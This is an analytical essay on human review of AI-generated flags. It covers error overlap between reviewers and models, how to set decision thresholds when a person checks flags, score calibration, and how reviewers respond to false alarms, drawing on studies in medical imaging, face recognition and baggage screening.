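The formulas for independent errors predict about 74 problems under "either" and 45 under "both", almost exactly the observed counts. One reason is that the two systems had different evidence. The agents found seven of the eight problems with keyboard use and the vision-language model found none, presumably because a screenshot does not show what happens when someone presses a key. The vision-language model did slightly better on colour contrast, finding four of five problems to the agents' three.

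The two systems' false alarms overlapped more than chance would predict. Independent errors would have produced about 76 false alarms when either system's flag was enough and 10 when both had to flag a case, but the actual numbers were 63 and 23. As a result, requiring agreement raised precision to only 66%, rather than the expected 81% or so. Agreement between two systems is weak evidence when the same appearances mislead both. This can also happen with a person and a model, for example when two strangers' faces look alike to both the reviewer and the software.

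However, some of the shared false alarms may have been real problems. Mishra and colleagues treated a record as negative if the expert report did not mention a problem, and the experts may not have checked every requirement on every page. The researchers marked 27 of the agents' 53 false alarms as possible discoveries. If all 27 were real, the agents' precision would rise from 56% to 78%.

Mishra and colleagues calculated these combinations afterwards from saved results. No auditor worked through the combined list, so the figures don't show how many false alarms an auditor would reject or how long the work would take. Adding the vision-language model's flags to the agents' flags would give an auditor seven more problems and ten more false alarms. This is worthwhile if rejecting ten false alarms is less of a burden than finding the seven problems another way, or missing them.

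### Misses that nobody recorded

Overlap is easy to underestimate when the list of positives comes from the same people and models under test. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) asked four experienced inspectors and two AI models to find usability defects in screenshots of a prototype for hospital staff. The 127 defects they found together became the reference list. The inspectors found 72 of them and Gemini, one of the models, found 55. They had only 20 in common, so together they covered 107, or 84%.

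Independent errors would have given 75%, so the inspectors and Gemini seem to complement each other unusually well. But this list, like the reference labels in the video annotation experiment, omits any defects that everyone missed. If the prototype had 198 defects, including 71 that everyone missed, the same counts would fit independent errors exactly, and the combined recall would be 54%. If everyone missed more than 71, the errors would overlap more than they would by chance.

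Labels from another source avoid much of this problem. In cancer screening, registries and later diagnoses reveal cancers that nobody noticed at the time. In software, developers can plant known faults in a program or web page and count how many the reviewers and the model find, although planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

### The blood-vessel experiment

Inkpen and colleagues first measured how well people did on positives and on negatives without help, then gave them assistants tuned in different ways. The 58 participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, an online project for Alzheimer's research, who watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing (negative) or has stalled (positive).

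After 20 practice videos, each volunteer judged 40 videos alone. They then judged 40 with an assistant and were told the right answer after each one. The test was a final 40 videos with the assistant but without feedback. Half of the videos at each stage showed stalled vessels. The researchers simulated three assistants so that they could set the error rates exactly, and assigned each volunteer to one of them. All three assistants were right 75% of the time.

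| | Balanced | High-precision | High-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | 75% | 55% | 95% |
| True negative rate | 75% | 95% | 55% |
| Precision, half of vessels stalled | 75% | 92% | 68% |
| F1, half of vessels stalled | 75% | 69% | 79% |
| Precision, one in five stalled | 43% | 73% | 35% |

The last row uses the mix in the ordinary Stall Catchers game, where flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones. With that mix, the high-precision assistant would be right 87% of the time and the high-recall one 63%. They were equally accurate in the experiment only because it showed equal numbers of both kinds of vessel.

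Working alone, the volunteers recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. Their weakness was missing stalls, so the high-recall assistant was the natural complement. The changes between the unaided stage and the final one fit this expectation:

| Assistant | Recall, alone and assisted | True negative rate, alone and assisted | Accuracy, alone and assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 57%, 66% | 75%, 79% | 66%, 72% |
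| High-precision | 56%, 60% | 75%, 84% | 66%, 72% |
| High-recall | 59%, 72% | 77%, 81% | 68%, 77% |

Volunteers improved significantly only on measures where the assistant outperformed them, but they did not get worse on measures where it underperformed them. The high-recall assistant recognised 55% of flowing vessels, yet the share its users recognised rose from 77% to 81%. However, they did not take full advantage of its recall. If their errors and the assistant's were independent, accepting every "stalled" recommendation and adding the stalled vessels they found themselves would have given a recall of 98%, but they reached 72%.

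### Which wrong advice people rejected

When the assistant was wrong, users overruled it 68% of the time with the high-recall version, 56% with the balanced version and 48% with the high-precision version. The difference between the high-recall and high-precision groups was statistically significant.

The volunteers' unaided scores predict most of this difference. Nine in ten of the high-recall assistant's errors were flowing vessels that it called stalled, and volunteers were good at recognising flowing vessels. Based on their unaided scores, they would have been right on about 75% of the videos that this assistant got wrong, compared with 66% for the balanced assistant and 58% for the high-precision one, whose errors were mostly stalls that it called flowing. The actual rate was seven to ten percentage points lower in each group, so wrong advice misled people by a similar amount whether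 the assistant favoured recall or precision. This calculation assumes that the assistant erred on videos of typical difficulty. A real model might err more on videos that people also find hard, and its users would then overrule it less often.

Few volunteers could tell which type of error their assistant made more often, even after 40 videos with the right answers. Of the 33 people who answered the question and whose assistant did favor one type, nine named the right type and 21 thought the errors were evenly split. So knowing the assistant's weakness probably contributed little to the high-recall group's better rejection of wrong advice. The researchers did not tell the volunteers how the assistants were tuned, and a developer who does tell reviewers might get a different result.

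### Differences in skill

Inkpen and colleagues divided the volunteers into three groups by their unaided accuracy.

| Skill | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Agreed with right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 36% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 60% |
| High | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 80% |

The least skilled volunteers, who had been close to guessing, gained the most. Fifteen of the 16 improved, but as a group they stayed well below the assistant's 75% because they followed most of its wrong advice. The accuracy of the most skilled volunteers did not change, because their small gains from right advice were offset by small losses from wrong advice. In the middle group, 20 people improved and 11 got worse.

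The middle group is also where tuning seemed to matter. Its members' accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the high-recall assistant, from 66% to 70% with the balanced one, and from 68% to 72% with the high-precision one. Six of the eight people with the high-recall assistant ended up more accurate than the assistant, compared with two of 12 with the balanced one and five of 13 with the high-precision one.

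How people used the advice may explain some of this. Nineteen of the 58 volunteers reported following the assistant when they were unsure, which should work best if the assistant is strong where they are weak. In the middle group, four of these people had the high-recall assistant, and all four ended up more accurate than it was. Five had the balanced assistant, and four of them did worse than they had alone. Six other volunteers, all in the middle group, ignored their assistant, and four of them became less accurate.

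These numbers are very small, and the evidence for tuning is weaker than the percentages suggest. Across all 58 volunteers, the choice of assistant had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.55). The test had only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed, so an effect is still possible. Assisted volunteers averaged 73%, just below the assistant's own accuracy. The high-recall group reached 77%, slightly above the assistant, which is weak evidence of complementarity.

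The positive result for the middle group is based on eight people in the best condition, and the researchers formed the skill groups after collecting the data. They found a significant effect of the assistant within this group (p = 0.043). But the test they describe compares accuracy averaged over the unaided and assisted stages, so it doesn't directly show whether users of the high-recall assistant improved more than the others. Those users were already slightly more accurate when unaided. The study therefore gives stronger support for measuring people's errors on positives and negatives separately than for the high-recall setting.

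### When reviewers vary in skill

Professionals also vary in this way. The four usability inspectors in the study by Campos and colleagues each found between 22% and 47% of the defects on their joint list, and took between 35 minutes and nearly three hours.

The best setting can therefore differ between reviewers. In the face-blurring example where each surviving error did harm equal to half an hour of work, the high-recall setting was better only if the annotator rejected more than about 61% of the false alarms. If annotators rejected wrong boxes as often as the volunteers rejected wrong advice, the most skilled group (80%) would do better with the high-recall setting and the least skilled (36%) with the high-precision one. For the middle group (60%), the choice would hardly matter. This assumes that all three groups find half of the missed faces, but in practice S is likely to vary with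 skill too.

For each reviewer, a developer should record how many of the model's misses the reviewer finds unaided, how many of its correct flags the reviewer also finds, and how many of its false alarms the reviewer judges correctly. The developer should also record the time per case, the type of case, and the reviewer's experience, since a new employee's figures may soon be out of date.

Figures for individual reviewers need more cases than group averages do. A volunteer who truly recognises 57% of stalled vessels could easily score between 35% and 79% on the 20 stalled videos in one stage of the experiment. With 100 positives, the range narrows to about 47% to 67%. S needs the most data because it depends only on the positives that the model misses. If the model's recall is 90%, a test set needs 1,000 positives to contain 100 misses. Where that is impractical, pooling reviewers with similar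 experience gives steadier estimates, provided the developer chooses the groups before looking at the results.

The developer should also record how many people contributed to each human answer. Shi and colleagues found that unaided people at first appeared stronger on one set of questions because about seven of them had voted on each question, compared with about three in the assisted groups. On another set, their software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. If one person will review each case at work, the test should measure reviewers individually. If all reviewers must share one threshold, the developer should weight each reviewer's results by the number of cases that person will handle, because the people who volunteer for a test may not be those who do most of the reviewing.

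## Setting the threshold when a person will review

Once developers know roughly how reviewers perform with and without flags, they can choose a threshold by comparing the likely benefit of one more flag with its likely harm. The best threshold usually differs from the one that would suit a machine working alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled alarm systems in factories, cockpits and power plants, where an operator confirms or dismisses each alarm. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. In the model, a different setting was best for the operator and machine together, and adjusting it to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

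### A model acting alone

Suppose a model estimates that a case has probability p of being positive. Let V be the value of catching a positive instead of missing it, and L the loss from acting on a false alarm. Acting gains pV on average and loses (1 − p)L, so a model that acts alone should act when

p > L / (V + L)

If catching a positive saves the equivalent of 100 minutes of work and acting on a false alarm wastes 20, the threshold is 20 / 120, or 0.167. Five false alarms then waste as much time as one catch saves.

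*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend more extensive surgery when that probability is at least 10%. This threshold implies that the benefit of more extensive surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of the same surgery on a benign one.

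Van Calster and colleagues advise against picking the threshold that maximises a statistical measure, because such measures contain hidden assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is. Of the 32 performance measures they examined, only F1 failed both of their tests. It does not reliably reward correct probabilities, and it takes the harm from errors into account, but not properly. They also object to targets such as "at least 90% recall". The same target can require very different thresholds depending on the prevalence and the true negative rate, and it doesn't account for how many more false alarms come with the last few catches.

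### Adding the reviewer

When a person reviews the flags, a flag has an effect only if it changes what the reviewer does. The calculation needs four more quantities:

- h, the chance that the reviewer catches a positive that has a flag
- u, the chance that the reviewer catches the same positive without a flag
- f, the chance that the reviewer accepts a false flag
- c, the cost of checking a flag

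If the case is positive, the flag raises the chance of a catch from u to h, which is worth (h − u)V. If the case is negative, the flag causes an average loss of fL. The reviewer spends c either way. The flag is therefore worth showing when

p(h − u)V > c + (1 − p)fL

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives

p × ((h − u)V + fL) > c + fL

and the threshold is

p* = (c + fL) / ((h − u)V + fL)

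When the model acts alone, every flag takes effect (h = 1 and f = 1), nobody finds the positives it doesn't flag (u = 0) and checking costs nothing (c = 0), so the formula reduces to L / (V + L).

The table keeps V at 100 and L at 20, and assumes that checking a flag takes two minutes and that reviewers catch 95% of flagged positives.

| | u | f | Threshold | False flags worth showing to gain one correct flag |
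|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts alone | – | – | 0.167 | 5 |
| Reviewer finds half of the positives unaided | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 14 |
| Reviewer finds nine in ten unaided | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reviewer finds half, but accepts half of false flags | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.218 | 3.6 |

If a case has a 10% chance of being positive, a model acting alone should leave it, because acting gains 10 minutes on average and loses 18. With the reviewer in the second row, showing a flag gains 4.5 minutes and loses 2.9, so the flag is worthwhile. The reviewer prevents most of the damage from false alarms, so the developer can accept more of them.

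The reviewer in the third row would find nearly all the positives anyway. A flag adds only five percentage points to the chance of catching a positive but still takes two minutes to check, so it has to be right about half the time. In the last row, the reviewer gives little protection against false alarms, so the threshold is higher than for the model alone, even though the reviewer misses half of the positives.

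Review lowers the threshold whenever

c < (h − u − f) × VL / (V + L)

In the example, this means h − u must exceed f by at least 0.12. For a reviewer with f = 0.05 and h = 0.95, the threshold should be lower than it would be for the model alone only if the reviewer would find fewer than 78% of the positives unaided. If c is greater than (h − u)V, no flag is worth showing, however high the model's confidence.

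These figures apply to the least certain flag the reviewer sees. With a threshold of 0.065, most flags have a higher probability, so overall precision can be far above 6.5%.

Horvitz (1999) reached a similar result in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, an email assistant that could open the user's calendar, ask whether to open it, or do nothing. An unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking is less useful than acting when the user wants the action. LookOut therefore had a lower threshold for asking than for acting. A flag shown to a reviewer resembles LookOut's question. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar formula that OpenAI's developers use for comments on code.

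### Assumptions behind the rule

The formula assumes that reviewers wrongly mark negative cases only when the AI flags them. If reviewers also make this mistake without a flag, f should be the increase in the error rate that the flag causes. For example, if they would wrongly mark 3% of the same negative cases without a flag and 5% with one, f is 0.02.

It also leaves out the time a reviewer spends adding items that the AI missed. Where adding an item is slow, as in video annotation, a flag saves time even on positives that the reviewer would have found anyway, which lowers the threshold further.

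Another assumption is that checking one flag doesn't affect the reviewer's other work, but every minute spent on a flag can delay the cases waiting behind it. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the more harm this delay does, the higher the risk of error must be for a check to be worthwhile. If delay raised the total time lost per check in the example from two minutes to six, the threshold would rise from 0.065 to 0.152. A low threshold can itself cause such delays because it gives reviewers more to check.

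The most doubtful assumption is that h, u and f stay the same when the threshold moves. The face-recognition experiment described below shows that f can more than double.

### Estimating each quantity

V and L are judgements about consequences, and experts disagree about them. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumour model, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false alarms per correct flag. A developer can compare the cases flagged at each end of such a range. If they are much the same, the disagreement doesn't need settling.

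For c, a developer often can't do better than an average. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out a similar rule for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. A suggestion is worth showing only if the programmer is likely enough to accept it to justify the time spent waiting for and reading it. They tried to predict the reading time for each suggestion, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation and was hardly better than using the median for all of them.

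Mozannar and colleagues decided whether to show a suggestion by predicting how likely the programmer was to accept it. In records from 535 programmers, their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 95% of those. But acceptance is a risky substitute for value, because the quality of the suggestions could fall when the researchers used predicted acceptance to choose which one to display.

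The value of u should come from positives that score near the threshold, because those are the cases a change in the threshold affects. In the breast cancer data discussed earlier, radiologists found 70% of all cancers but only 45% of those the AI missed. With the costs in the example and h at 0.95, the threshold would be 0.115 if u were 0.70 and 0.059 if u were 0.45. But h may also be lower for these cases, since a tumour that is hard to see can remain so with a box around it. If h were 0.6 and u were 0.45, the threshold would be 0.188.

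Measuring h and f requires a test in which reviewers see the flags. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports a suitable design. Six radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients without assistance and then with flags from either a high-recall or a high-precision setting. After a month's break, they repeated the process with the other setting. The correct answers came from CT scans. The unaided readings give u, and the assisted readings give h and f for each setting, all from the same radiologists and cases.

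In that study, the extra flags were not worthwhile for pulmonary opacities, which are patches or lumps in the lungs. The radiologists' true negative rate was higher with the high-precision setting, and their recall did not differ significantly between the two settings. Raising a model's recall may therefore not detectably raise the recall of the people who use it.

A developer without such a study can collect the data during a trial period. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes that experts first practise on cases where mistakes do no harm. The developer records each expert's first decision, their confidence in it and whether they accept advice that contradicts it, then uses these records to predict when that expert will accept advice. The method penalises advice only when it contradicts the expert, because advice that agrees changes nothing and takes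 little time to consider. In simulations, advisers built this way added more value than ordinary ones and avoided making experts' decisions worse. The simulations used real data about human behaviour, but the approach still needs to be tested in a workplace.

### Why the scores need calibration

The formula gives a probability, but many models produce scores that are not accurate probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 0.2 are positive. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) points out that the link between costs and threshold holds under perfect calibration.

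A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of the ovarian tumour model's probabilities by 100 would not change how well it ranks patients. But no patient would then reach the 10% threshold, including those who almost certainly had cancer.

Smaller errors matter too, especially at low thresholds. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.065 but only 2% of the cases with that score are positive. Each such flag gains 0.9 minutes on average but uses almost three. To check for this, the developer can count the positives among labelled cases with scores near the threshold. A hundred cases are too few, because a true rate of 6.5% could easily produce anything from 2 to 12 positives. With a thousand, the usual range is about 50 to 80.

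A change in prevalence also makes a model's scores miscalibrated. Suppose a model was trained on data in which half of the cases are positive, and reviewers will use it where 1% are. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the developer can correct each score by dividing its odds, p / (1 − p), by 99. A threshold of 0.065 on the corrected probabilities is equivalent to 0.87 on the original scores. A developer who applied the 0.065 threshold to the original scores would send reviewers far too many false alarms.

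The probabilities must also apply to the same unit the reviewer is judging. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that well-calibrated scores for the pieces of a text do not necessarily give a calibrated probability for the whole document. If a form has 20 fields and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the form has about an 18% chance of containing an error.

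### Which errors remain

Whether a lower threshold helps depends on which errors reviewers are better at correcting. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* measured how often people corrected the false alarms and misses of an AI system that read photographs of the retina before they did. For age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, different combinations of readers corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms but only 3% to 30% of its misses.

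A lower threshold should help with such reviewers. When the researchers raised the AI's target recall from 95% to 99.5%, recall after review rose from 85% to 94% with one combination of readers and from 92% to 97% with another. The true negative rate fell by 2.5 percentage points with both. If catching a case is worth five times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the change is worthwhile when more than about 5% of the people screened have the disease with the first combination, or 9% with the second. This calculation leaves out the increase in human readings, from about 1.05 per image to between 1.10 and 1.17.

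### The face-recognition experiment

Edakoth and colleagues found that stricter thresholds leave false matches that are harder to reject, so f can depend on the threshold. They used passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people, which gave nearly nine million comparisons between different people. For each of four commercial face-recognition algorithms, they found the thresholds at which 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 of every million comparisons would wrongly pass as a match. These four thresholds bound three levels of security.

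At each level, the researchers took the three pairs of photographs of different people that the algorithm had scored as most alike, and added three pairs that each showed the same person. Each of the 801 untrained reviewers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The reviewers did not see the algorithm's verdict.

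Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest level, about 10% at the middle level and 21% at the highest. Multiplying the number of false matches at each level by the share reviewers accepted gives the total that would survive review at each threshold.

| False matches that pass the threshold, per million comparisons | False matches left after review | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 or 89 | 9% |
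| 100 | 11 or 12 | 11–12% |
| 10 | 2 or 3 | 19–29% |

The experiment did not cover the one false match in a million that scores above the strictest threshold, but the ranges allow for it. Far fewer errors remain at stricter thresholds, so a falling rejection rate is not in itself a reason to choose a lenient one. It does mean that review adds less protection than the rejection rate at a lenient threshold would suggest.

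The lenient setting is worthwhile only if enough of the extra flags are true matches. Reviewers here see only flagged pairs, so u is zero, and h is about 0.67. With the costs from the earlier example and f at 0.085, gaining one true match justifies showing reviewers up to about 18 false ones. Suppose police search a database in which one comparison in 1,000 involves the same person. Moving from the second threshold in the table to the first would add 900 false matches per million comparisons and at most ten true ones, because the algorithms miss no more than 1% of true matches. That is at least 90 false matches for each true one, and wrongly accusing someone surely does more harm than the example's costs reflect.

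The balance can be the reverse at a passport gate. Nearly every traveller is who they claim to be, so the pairs that pass a lenient threshold but fail a stricter one may include many more true matches than false ones. The lenient threshold could then spare many honest travellers a delay, and reviewers are best at catching the easy false matches that it lets through.

The experiment's numbers may not apply well elsewhere. Choosing the hardest pairs probably made f too high. Hiding the algorithm's result may have made both f and h too low, because real reviewers often know that the algorithm has reported a match, which could lead them to accept more matches, both false and true. Real photographs are also often worse than those in the experiment, and larger databases contain closer lookalikes.

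The experiment had many reviewers but only 39 different pairs. Only six of those pairs showed the same person, so the finding that people reject a third of true matches depends heavily on those six. Comparisons between algorithms have the same weakness. At the highest level, the reported results imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last, but each figure comes from three pairs. The increase in f from the lowest level to the highest is better supported because it combines all four algorithms.

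### Designing recommendations around the response

Setting a threshold adjusts how many recommendations people see. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ask more generally which recommendation to make in each case, given how people will respond. In their model, an algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no or make no recommendation, and the person either follows the recommendation or makes their own decision. A recommendation changes the decision only when the person follows it and would otherwise have decided differently, so the designer should consider what is best for those cases. An automated system would make the decision that is best across all similar cases, which may be wrong for the cases the recommendation changes.

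They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants and could see which job each had applied for. The algorithm had only each applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Either piece of information, used perfectly, gave the right decision 76% of the time.

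| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | Don't hire | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | – | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm makes the best decisions possible from personality alone. The complementary algorithm differs only in recommending against type E applicants. About 60% of these applicants were good, so an algorithm acting alone should hire them. But participants already knew that the engineers were good and could ignore a recommendation against them, and fewer than half of the type E applicants for the other jobs were good. Changing this one recommendation lowered the algorithm's own accuracy from 76% to 72%,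 but its users made more correct decisions. They achieved complementarity, meaning that they did better than either unaided people or the best algorithm alone.

Such a result was easier to achieve in the game than it would be in most workplaces, because participants could see how job, personality and quality were related and received an explanation of their algorithm. About 35% of those who started failed the initial comprehension questions and could not take part. Of the 961 participants who then received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong, and in this group the differences were mostly not significant. Recommendations designed to complement people may work only if people understand when to overrule them.

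The designers of the game also knew exactly what participants knew. A developer who lacks this knowledge can start from records of unaided decisions and look for mistakes. Among cases of a given type that reviewers judged negative, let m be the share that were actually positive. Let κ (kappa) be how many times likelier reviewers are to follow a recommendation that corrects a mistake than one that causes a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess's rule is to recommend "positive" when

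m ≥ L / (κV + L)

A matching test applies to recommending "negative", and if both tests succeed, the designer picks the recommendation with the larger guaranteed gain. This rule provably gives the best worst-case result under the paper's assumptions, one of which is that the algorithm's presence does not make people's own decisions worse.

The formula applies the earlier threshold to cases that the reviewer would otherwise pass over, and leaves out the time spent checking. If reviewers follow good and bad recommendations equally often, κ is 1 and the threshold is 0.167, the same as for the model alone. The reviewer who finds half of the positives unaided and 95% with flags accepts 90% of correct flags on cases they would have missed. If they also accept 5% of false flags, κ is 18 and the threshold falls to 0.011. Including two minutes of checking raises it to 0.033.

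The model's usual score is not directly comparable with m because it doesn't account for the reviewer's decision. If a case has a score of 0.2 and a reviewer who finds half of all positives has judged it negative, the chance that it is positive is only about 0.11, even if that reviewer never raises false alarms. Correcting the score for the reviewer's decision matters wherever people decide before seeing the model's answer.

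However, records of unaided decisions do not reveal κ. In the hiring game, the rule produced the predictive algorithm for intermediate values of κ and the complementary one for high values, and the unaided data did not show which would work better. McLaughlin and Spiess also tried using the experimental results to pick the most successful recommendation for each personality type, but this produced the triage algorithm, whose users had made fewer correct decisions than users of the complementary one.

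That method assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way whatever else the algorithm recommends. They may not, because a recommendation to hire means less if the algorithm recommends almost everyone. Thresholds have the same problem. A developer might lower the threshold to 0.065 because reviewers catch 95% of flagged positives, but the additional false alarms could make reviewers dismiss flags more readily. If they then caught only 70%, the right threshold would be 0.143. The developer therefore needs to measure h, u and f again at the new setting, and may have to adjust the threshold more than once.

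## How reviewers react to false alarms and misses

Moving the threshold also changes reviewers' habits. They dismiss flags more readily after many false alarms, which lowers K (the share of correct flags they keep). When a lower threshold leaves fewer misses, they may also search unflagged material less carefully, which would lower S (the share of the model's misses they find).

### Two responses

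The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on a flag, from reliance, which means treating a case as negative or turning to other work when no flag appears.

A perfectly rational reviewer would base trust in flags on precision, and decide how carefully to search unflagged cases from the share of them that are positive. In the invented example of 10,000 cases with 100 positives, precision is 15% and about one unflagged case in 940 is positive. If the false alarms doubled, precision would fall to 8%, but the share of positives among unflagged cases would barely change, rising to about one in 890. The reviewer should then become more sceptical of flags but search unflagged cases just as carefully as before.

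### The gauge experiment

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 test trials. Judging whether it had left the range took some mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm, and each of the others had an alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

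| Alarm | Failures signalled (of 40) | False alarms | Detection score (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The score d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells positives from negatives, regardless of how readily they answer "positive". It equals z(recall) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

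Both faulty alarms, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses, were right in 60% of trials. The first had a much higher F1 score (71% against 33%), but its users detected failures less well and more slowly than users of the second, and less well than people with no alarm. They accepted 93% of its correct flags and 35% of its false ones. When it correctly signalled a failure, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, probably because they had learned to check the gauge before acting. Users of the miss-prone alarm took 0.37 seconds.

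False alarms also affected what people did when the alarm was silent. The false-alarm-prone alarm never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they kept the target centred less well during silent periods than users of the perfect alarm, presumably because they were still watching the gauge. Misses had a narrower effect. Users of the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed, but when it sounded, they responded as quickly as users of the perfect alarm. *On the relation between reliance and compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) also found that people's tendency to act on alerts was fairly stable and unaffected by irrelevant information.

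Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them at once and may come to see the whole system as unreliable. But the experiment favoured the miss-prone alarm, because misses did little harm to students who could read the gauge well without help. That alarm sounded only eight times in 80 trials, so its users worked almost unaided. Each group had only eight people, and the researchers dropped one person from the miss-prone group. The result therefore doesn't show that misses are the lesser problem where people find positives hard to see.

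### How many dismissed flags cancel the gain

The earlier example of 1,000 faces shows how large a reaction has to be before it changes the choice of threshold. Annotators who found half of the faces the AI missed ended with 900 faces under setting A (high precision) and 975 under setting B (high recall). B would lose this lead if annotators using it wrongly dismissed 75 of its 950 correct flags, or about 8%, while those using A dismissed none.

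The break-even point depends on the annotators' other habits. If B's annotators also stop looking for missed faces, 50 wrong dismissals (about 5%) are enough to reach it. If A's annotators dismiss 5% of A's correct flags, B's annotators can dismiss up to 12% of B's before reaching it.

The students in the gauge experiment dismissed 7% of correct flags from an alarm with 56% precision. Setting B has 80% precision, and an annotator can see at a glance whether a box contains a face, so B would probably keep its lead. In tasks where correct flags are hard to confirm, people may dismiss far more than 8% of them.

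### Airport screeners

Baggage screening is such a task. Software draws a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive, and a screener decides whether to send the bag for a further search. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, describes a simulation with professional screeners. Two of the simulated detectors were equally good at telling explosives from harmless objects, so comparing them is close to comparing two thresholds on a single model. One had a recall of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and the other had 60% and 5%. About 30% of the first detector's flags were right, compared with 50% of the second's.

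Screeners using the high-recall detector dismissed about half of its correct flags on bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like harmless organic material. They therefore found only about 43% of these explosives through its flags. They would find as many through the high-precision detector's flags if they accepted 72% of the correct ones.

Screeners accepted 28% of all flags from the high-recall detector and 48% from the high-precision one, close to the share that was correct in each case. CASRA reads this as evidence that people adjust their compliance to a system's precision. But part of the increase would occur even if screeners judged every flag exactly as before, because more of the flags were correct. Accepting 30% of flags when 30% are correct is also fine if the accepted flags are the correct ones, but the overall acceptance rate can't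 show whether they are, because it combines correct and false flags.

The screeners accepted correct flags more often than false ones. Those using the high-recall detector cleared so many of its false alarms that they sent about as many harmless bags for a search as those using the high-precision detector.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) measured both responses in a later experiment with 98 screeners. The bombs were inside electronic devices, either in a separate tray or in a packed bag. The software flagged 12 of 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so its recall was 75% and its precision 26%.

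| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags kept (K) | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs found (S) | 40% | 18% |
| False flags accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Recall after review, from R × K + (1 − R) × S | 54% | 39% |

When devices lay in trays, screeners found more bombs with the flags than without them. But with either arrangement, they found far fewer than the 75% that the software had flagged. With packed bags, screeners dismissed more correct flags, probably because they looked at the framed area and could not make out a bomb, and they missed more of the unflagged bombs.

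Huegli and colleagues attribute the second problem to screeners trusting the software too much when it raised no flag. That may be part of the cause, but bombs inside electronics are hard to find with or without software. Only four bombs in each arrangement had no flag, so the figures for S are rough, and they do not separate the effect of less careful searching from the difficulty of finding the bombs. The evidence that screeners dismissed correct flags is stronger.

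### When positives are rare

Most of these experiments contain far more positives than real work does. The gauge failed in half of the trials, and 12.5% of the images in the 2022 baggage experiment contained a prohibited item. At real checkpoints, about 2–4% of images do, and even that rate is artificially high because airports insert recorded images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags (threat image projection) and send testers through with dummy items. Only 1–2% of images contain a real or simulated explosive.

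When targets are rare, the detector's precision falls, which gives reviewers more reason to dismiss its flags. At a prevalence of 1–2%, the high-recall detector's flags would be right only 4–8% of the time, compared with 30% in the simulation. If screeners dismissed half of the correct flags on hard targets when 30% of flags were right, they might dismiss more at a real checkpoint.

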